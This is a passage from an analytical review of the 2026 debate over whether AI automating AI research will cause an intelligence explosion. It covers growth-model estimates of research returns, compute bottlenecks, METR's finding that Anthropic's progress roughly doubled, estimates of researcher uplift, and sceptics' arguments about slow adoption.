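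If each generation takes some minimum time, efficiency never becomes infinite, but it can still grow extremely fast. For example, if each generation took three months and squared the efficiency of the one before, efficiency would rise from a score of 2 to 65,536 in a year. Ord regards this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, as the default form of an explosion in models with separate generations. His result counts against a literal mathematical singularity, but much less against a fast takeoff.

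### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has observed AI research without humans, so economists infer r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several published estimates and adds a new one, shown in the last row of this table.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
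|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first analysis | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second analysis | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Recent AI efficiency and company staffing | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes a value below it.

Chan and colleagues used the second vision analysis, the language-model estimate and a third estimate from the same researchers, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. Averaging across the three fields gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

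The average λ in that calculation, 1.40, is odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends far more on whether r is above 1 than on λ.

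The historical estimates may be too high because computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains when there is a lot of computing power for training than when there is little. A loop running on fixed hardware would miss some of those gains. The estimates may also be too low, because most ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and they may undervalue gains in ability that no number of extra researchers could match. The measure of research effort is also rough, since Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field.

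### Compute for experiments

The model so far treats research as thinking alone, but researchers also test their ideas by training AI systems, which takes computing power, or compute. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on its chips, but they may then have to wait for the compute to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute (σ), which measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use about σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute. If σ is high, careful thought can replace many experiments.

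Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions under which AI researchers on fixed hardware would produce an explosion:

- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.
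- If σ equals 1, λ(1 − γ) must be greater than β, where γ is the weight of compute in research. If γ is one half, r must be above 2.
- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simpler model.

The boundary at σ = 1 is sharper in the mathematics than it would be in a company. Suppose labour and compute start with equal weight. With σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double effective research effort. With σ at 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting level, and a million times as many researchers would raise effective effort about 88-fold. The bottleneck would eventually limit progress, but a great deal of progress could happen first.

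To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. Taken at face value, these data give σ = 2.58, which would make an explosion possible if r is high enough.

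The same history gives a different estimate if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model. Models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10 when they counted these experiments instead of raw compute. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

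Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate fell to 0.89, on the other side of the boundary, when they calculated compute prices differently.

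More efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck by itself, because it stretches the compute for experiments and for frontier models equally. Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs to large ones, but they would have to keep getting better at it to escape the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve these extrapolations, though they call the evidence mixed and ask companies for more data.

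They also discuss limits that neither r nor σ captures. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, so models will need other material, such as their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Some research tasks may resist automation. Training runs take months, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training is over. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence. That is a fair reading, but consistency is a weak test when there is hardly any evidence about several of these limits.

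### Efficiency and capability

The standard model treats a more efficient AI as a larger number of equally able researchers. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour, since the researchers don't get any smarter. To illustrate the problem, Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

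Tadepalli's October 2026 paper separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work each chip produces on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly, but the research is still limited by how fast humans finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

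Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli gets 1.07 for efficiency by comparing the growth in AI efficiency, which has been about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth in research staff at leading companies, which has been about 2.4-fold.

The capability figure is based on METR's time horizon and how research work divides between short and long tasks. On Tadepalli's central assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The returns are 3.45 after allowing for the growth that came from extra computing power.

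Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges span noisy published evidence from a period when humans still did most of the research.

The capability figure is subject to all the doubts about whether METR's tasks resemble real research, but it has a wide margin. At the central values, the capability condition would still be met if the horizon grew about 70% more slowly. Efficiency has almost no margin, and estimates of its growth differ by a factor of more than ten. One estimate, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, implies that efficiency more than triples each year. Another includes only the gains that don't depend on scale and is about 9% a year, which would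 put the efficiency returns near 0.1. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

The model omits some of the things that believers and sceptics care about most. It doesn't include experimental compute, so it can't settle the dispute over σ. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient, and it never reaches full automation. "AI 2027" relies heavily on superhuman research judgement, so the 49% figure can't really be used to judge its scenario.

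### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with nearly any other technology, but without a runaway loop of self-improvement. He calculates from current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

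The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, later summarised the debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). According to Smith, Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and that there is no sign yet of acceleration. Naam adds that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view from spending data. They find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

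Rising costs alone don't determine whether an explosion occurs, because the growth model already includes them as β. An explosion can occur despite steeply diminishing returns if the supply of AI researchers grows even faster. Spending records from years when humans did nearly all the work are good evidence about β, but they can't directly show how a workforce of AI researchers would grow.

Naam's September argument from a lack of acceleration is now weaker, because METR's November assessment of Anthropic found an acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. However, progress can speed up without a self-sustaining loop, and Anthropic was still adding people and chips.

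Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times is harder to judge. He charts the loop's strength with a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by nine economists. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called their own estimates of the model's parameters very loose and a first draft. They saw many ways an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data and compute, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and would not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam may be right that the loop is far too weak today, but it could strengthen as AI takes over more of the research. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

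In October, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubted that the millions of AI researchers a company might run in parallel would bring dramatic gains in capability. In terms of the growth model, he is claiming that λ is low. This may be his best point, because halving λ also halves r, which would push every central estimate in the table of returns below 1. The historical figures do allow for duplicated effort, but among human researchers with different training and ideas. Millions of copies of one model might duplicate each other's work much more.

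In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) also accepts that AI tools are transforming research and expects them to contribute to a year or more of rapid progress, but he does not think AI improving AI will lead to a fast takeoff.

Dwarkesh Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is the most direct reply to the sceptics. Patel repeats his long-standing view that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive as office workers. But he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 had solved a Millennium Prize problem by the autumn of 2026. He argues that in both fields a computer can check the results, so AI can practise thousands of times, and that much of the progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas across neighbouring areas.

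The comparison with mathematics works well for some of the research. Researchers can quickly check whether a change to the training code helps a small model learn faster. But checking whether it still helps a model a thousand times larger may take an experiment on nearly that scale, whereas a mathematician's proof needs no such test. A company can run only a few of these large experiments on fixed hardware.

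## Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research

Economists had to estimate the strength of the feedback loop using data from years when people did nearly all the research. By the autumn of 2026, AI companies were using their own models heavily and had begun to disclose the results, which provided more direct evidence.

Labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work because of AI, is easily confused with the speed-up of AI progress as a whole. The overall speed-up is smaller because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase just because researchers work faster.

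### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR accepts no payment for such work but uses the models for free. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR saw scores for unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that its staff did not have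 unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this highly uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to work with vague goals.

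The estimate of 1.9 depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models raised it from about 1.7. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices in the analysis.

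When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the apparent acceleration an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its scores may be the better guide to real progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

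Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Even the people who saw everything found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

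The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's record is some reason to do so. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for failing to support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with the company about whether its July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

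### Cotra's estimate of labour uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to estimate how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation treats capability as effective compute and assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms normally supply a share a of the growth in effective compute, then doubling overall growth requires them to improve

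1 + 1/a

times as fast as before. The result is 3 if algorithms normally supply half the growth and 2.5 if they supply two thirds. Cotra's own estimate for a full doubling is also about 2.5 to 3. Cotra widened this to a range of 2 to 3, because METR's speed-up is uncertain and AI may have caused only part of it.

The next step goes from algorithms to people. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, in the form

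speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute has stayed on its old trend, the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Doubling the speed takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. This happens sooner when progress is faster, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Human hiring has continued at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply the extra labour. Because Anthropic had already had several months of faster progress, Cotra raised the estimate of today's uplift to about 10, but called it very uncertain.

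The answer is very sensitive to the size of the speed-up because of the squaring in the second step. The table shows the results for several speed-ups, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Labour uplift if algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress | Labour uplift if they supply half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
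| 2.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 3.0 | 16 | 25 |

The speed-ups METR would find unsurprising, 1.3 to 3, are therefore consistent with an uplift anywhere from 2 to 25. The equal weighting of labour and compute is also assumed for convenience rather than measured. If labour is a poorer substitute for experiments than the formula implies, a given speed-up requires an even larger uplift and may be impossible. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

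An uplift of 10 is an extraordinary claim, since even hiring ten times as many researchers would not match it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calls this kind of uplift "serial labour acceleration". An acceleration of 4 is as useful as having every employee, without AI, do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos had achieved even an acceleration of 4.

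Cotra found some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that AI made them about 12 times as fast. But the reports were emoji reactions to Slack polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. People are also poor judges of their own speed-up. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. They had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff and used far weaker models, so the trial doesn't show that today's staff overestimate their speed-up, but it does make the match between 10 and 12 much less impressive.

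### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of efficiency and capability appeared a month earlier, at first largely accepted METR's findings. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people had updated too quickly.

One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if researchers work no faster. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has very probably increased its experimental compute, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments.

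This seems a serious gap in the case for an uplift of 10. In Cotra's formula, twice the experimental compute halves the labour needed, so the range of 4 to 9 becomes 2 to 4.5, which is still a large uplift. Nobody has published figures that would show whether Anthropic's experimental compute did double. In a partly similar case, OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per researcher in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), but noted that its available compute had also grown significantly.

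Tadepalli also finds the uplift implausible. An uplift of 7, enough to explain most of Anthropic's acceleration, implies that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts Anthropic's researchers would agree. The 98% figure is also close to the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher. If an uplift of 7 or more is real, that milestone may be very near, as the AI Futures Project now forecasts.

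OpenAI gave its own staff a similar choice for the November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts both answers into an uplift of about 1.3.

In Greenblatt's model, research speed rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with experimental compute to the power 0.45, so losing 30% of the compute cuts research speed by about 15%. Researchers would have to work 1.34 times as fast to make up for it. Tadepalli's figures imply that a team needs about four times as many people to go twice as fast, so a labour speed-up of 1.29 times would offset losing 40% of the team. An uplift of 1.3 times would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

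However, the question used GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, as the baseline rather than no AI. The answers therefore leave out whatever uplift GPT-5.2 already provided, while the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff presumably includes it. Also, if a few heavy users contribute much of the progress, their uplift matters more than the median researcher's. In August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Tadepalli expects the true uplift at Anthropic to be slightly higher than 1.3.

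Code output suggests a figure in between. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding makes up half of research and nothing else has sped up, a formula like Cotra's gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The uplift falls to 2 if AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, and lower still if much of the new code is barely useful. It would be higher if tasks other than coding have also sped up.

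Researchers can use AI constantly and still gain only modestly, because the work that still needs people limits the overall gain. OpenAI's other data show that by mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in the November data, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

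Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. Six months earlier, its best public model was far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Tadepalli had stopped counting it as a leading competitor. Its newest Gemini models closed most of that gap, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If better internal AI were now deciding which companies lead, DeepMind should have fallen further behind.

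I give this less weight than the other objections would suggest it deserves at first sight.

DeepMind may have caught up by using more chips or by adopting ideas from other companies. Public models are also weak evidence of what each company has in-house, and Tadepalli accepts that a gap probably remains between their internal models.

### Automation and explosion

If METR is right about the acceleration, that would still be much better evidence that AI will soon automate AI research than that progress will then explode. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought explains why by splitting the feedback loop into three stages and asking how much each should change people's minds.

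In the first stage, more capable AI provides more research labour, and Davidson revised his view of this stage substantially. Taken at face value, METR's findings mean that about two years' worth of progress on the capability index produced far more useful labour than he had expected. This stage largely determines when full automation arrives, so the evidence strongly suggests that it will arrive sooner than previously expected.

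The second stage, from labour to total research effort, depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, that extra labour barely helps. But Davidson considers it more plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. It also doesn't show how much of the progress depends on scale. Davidson's view of this stage therefore changed only slightly.

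In the third stage of the loop, research effort makes AI more capable. METR thinks that factors other than AI caused some of the acceleration in late 2025. If so, the same amount of effort may have started to produce more progress, which would be modest evidence for a stronger loop.

Doubts about one stage can strengthen the case for another. If AI added little labour, the faster progress still needs an explanation, and one is that each unit of effort now achieves more. Davidson allows an exception if hiring or experimental compute also grew faster, and Tadepalli suspects that compute did. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration is weaker evidence about all three stages.

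Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". Tadepalli adds that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long delay between that automation and superintelligence usually expect it because data in other fields is hard to collect, a difficulty METR's findings don't address.

### How well AI chooses experiments

Even if experimental compute is the bottleneck, AI can speed up research by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The eight tasks included selecting training data and fine-tuning models.

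Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in planning their experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that matched the expert's score in half the computing time has a "compute multiplier" of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

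The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold because scores tend to rise slowly late in a run, when a slightly better result can be equivalent to many hours of computing. But the multiplier suggests much faster improvement in AI's research ability since December 2025 than the scores do.

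None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this reflects the tasks more than a gap between AI and people. The strongest human experts, however, measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

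The tasks were also tidier than research at an AI company, with quick and reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Because the two drops were proportionally similar, there was no sign that progress is slower on messier problems. TasteVal did not test whether AI can decide which problems are worth working on, and its experiments ran one at a time on one chip, a tiny fraction of the scale at which companies train frontier models.

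## Why some researchers expect slower change

The AI Futures Project now expects AI companies to automate their own research in 2027. Most believers think that this would transform the world within a few years. Many researchers who accept the forecast about automation doubt that such a transformation would follow so quickly. Williams calls their position "responsible AI scepticism" and broadly shares it. These sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly, don't confidently predict that it is about to stall, and see no human ability that a machine couldn't in principle reproduce. Williams's examples include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

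### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as one more stage of AI research, so anything that speeds up the research also makes TED-AI arrive sooner. People with long timelines usually reject that assumption, because more AI research can't supply the data AI would need from other fields.

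A model can practice mathematics much more easily than most other fields. A model learning to run companies might have to wait a year to see whether a decision worked, and even then it would be hard to separate skill from luck. It could learn from thousands of companies at once, but only if they all let it make their decisions and shared the results.

The most famous AI result of 2026 came from mathematics, where results are unusually easy to check. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought it relied on resources that other fields lack. These included Lean, a language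 in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Lean's mathematical library, more than two million lines that at least hundreds of people had written over several years. Marcus doubted that these would help much with open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics.

Yudkowsky found the same proof alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as arguing that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He and Marcus disagree about almost everything else, but both think the AI succeeded because its work could be tested reliably. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a reason to expect an SAR soon, but a much weaker reason to expect TED-AI soon afterwards.

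Mowshowitz gives the usual reply, that companies could use an SAR to build better AI and would quickly get TED-AI. Human learning offers some support for this. A lawyer or manager can become an expert in a few thousand working days, so it must be possible to learn these skills from fairly little data, and an SAR could try to work out how. An SAR would also need good judgement about research directions, so its arrival would be evidence that AI can learn at least some skills that are hard to check.

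Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) add in *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views, that once people automate a task, computers generally become far better at it than humans. Their examples are board games and protein structure prediction, where AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals. But a Go program can play itself millions of times under exact rules, and the protein programs learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. The examples are good evidence that AI progress doesn't stop at human level, but they are little help in predicting progress in fields without good data or clear scores.

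So far, the evidence on open-ended work modestly favours the sceptics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Companies have released stronger models since then, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly. If agents keep failing at this kind of research, both the SAR and TED-AI would be delayed.

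### The slowest step

Even an AI that was better than people at every cognitive task would have to wait for some things to happen. If a share s of the time a process takes is fixed, and AI makes everything else k times as fast, the speed-up of the whole process is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If a fraction s of the time a task takes is fixed, the whole task can't become more than 1/s times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. When a tenth of the time is fixed, the limit is 10 times as fast, and making everything else 100 times as fast makes the whole task 9.2 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

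A century of technological progress in ten years would be a tenfold speed-up. Under the law, the fixed share would then have to be below 10%, even if AI could do everything else instantly. If AI made everything else 20 times as fast, the fixed share could be no more than about 5%.

Drug development is a common example. The illustrative figures below assume that a new drug takes 12 years, with five for discovery and laboratory work, six for trials in people and one for the regulator's review.

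| What AI changes | Discovery | Trials | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year | 12 years | 1.0 |
| Discovery is 10 times as fast | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Discovery is instant | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Discovery and review are instant | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Discovery is 10 times as fast and trials take half as long | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

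If clinical trials take as long as they do now, even a perfect drug designer could at most double the speed of drug development. Once discovery is ten times as fast, making it instant would save another six months, while halving the length of the trials would save three years.

However, the length of clinical trials limits how soon each drug arrives, not how many arrive. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them at the same time, ten times as many drugs would reach patients after a wait of about seven years. Hospitals would eventually run short of patients and staff for trials, but AI might also choose better candidates. If one candidate in ten now succeeds and AI raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs.

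Believers also reply that a superintelligence would find ways around the slow steps. It might simulate the human body well enough to replace some trials, or find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts how patients will do years later. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They complain that people often stop at the trial bottleneck without asking whether computer simulation or regulatory reform could make testing faster.

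The Covid vaccines are a useful precedent for both sides. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Governments and companies cut years from the usual process because they badly wanted to, but testing and manufacturing still took eleven months.

Some delays are harder to remove. The direct way to learn whether a drug is safe after five years of use is to have people take it for five years. A simulation could replace such a trial only if doctors had good reason to trust it, and the best reason would be a record of correct long-range predictions, which also takes years to build. The slowest-step argument is therefore sound, but turning it into a number requires knowing how much of the process can't be sped up, and for the economy as a whole that is a guess.

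### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fullest case that institutions will set the pace of change. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't predicting that AI will have a small effect. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

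They divide a technology's path into stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list four: inventing a method, turning it into products, early adoption, and adaptation. For AI, a language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is the product. In early adoption, individuals use such tools to make simple apps. In adaptation, people change their habits and institutions to make use of what is now possible. A breakthrough at the first stage doesn't automatically speed up the later ones. Narayanan also warns in the slides that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful.

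The thesis is about adoption, so it doesn't require AI progress to stall. In September 2025, a month after GPT-5's disappointing launch, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers might not quite understand the thesis if the launch had nudged them towards it. By the same reasoning, a series of impressive models doesn't refute the thesis. A better test would be whether companies, hospitals and courts start to work very differently within a few years.

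Their position in November 2026 is much the same. With Rishi Bommasani they are starting a research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. For example, they consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers, yet many people resist them. They also think that institutions need serious reform, and criticise those who want to preserve them as they are.

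One reply is that AI-run firms wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to adapt. They would have no employees to retrain or managers to persuade, and they could take customers from slower competitors. Similarly, when factories switched to electricity, owners gained fairly little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more from laying out factories around many small motors. The reply seems right about software and other digital services, where a new company can grow in weeks. But a new hospital or airline still needs buildings, licences and customers who trust it.

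Governments could remove some of those obstacles. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a blog post comparing the two views, notes that in "AI 2027" the United States and China, driven by profit and their rivalry, set up special economic zones free of some of the usual roadblocks. This is plausible, since governments do waive rules when they feel threatened, but a scenario can only illustrate how it might happen.

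Narayanan argues that a system's power also depends on where people deploy it, and that people control this environment. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes him making the point on a podcast. It's a good answer to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine can do anything. But this control is less secure than it sounds, because people who could slow down together may each refuse to do so alone if they fear that a rival won't.

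Narayanan may also have conceded more than the word "normal" suggests. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which he foresees that chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. In companies that did so, slow human decisions would no longer delay change much.

Slow adoption is also a poor argument against superintelligence itself, because AI companies can use their own systems immediately. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when AI reaches a given capability and when it affects the physical world. A company could have TED-AI in its data centres while most hospitals and courts still worked as they do today.

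### How much rarity should count

Williams first considers how likely the prediction is before looking at any specific evidence. Believers expect the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Because "crazy things rarely happen", he thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence.

Farming and industry are the usual examples of changes on the scale believers expect. Two such changes in about 12,000 years suggest a rough starting probability of 1 in 2,000 for any three-year period, and neither was nearly as fast as the change believers expect. People who start from different probabilities can agree about the evidence and still reach very different conclusions. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the believers are right as if they are wrong should move one person from 1 in 2,000 to about 5%, and another from 10% to about 92%.

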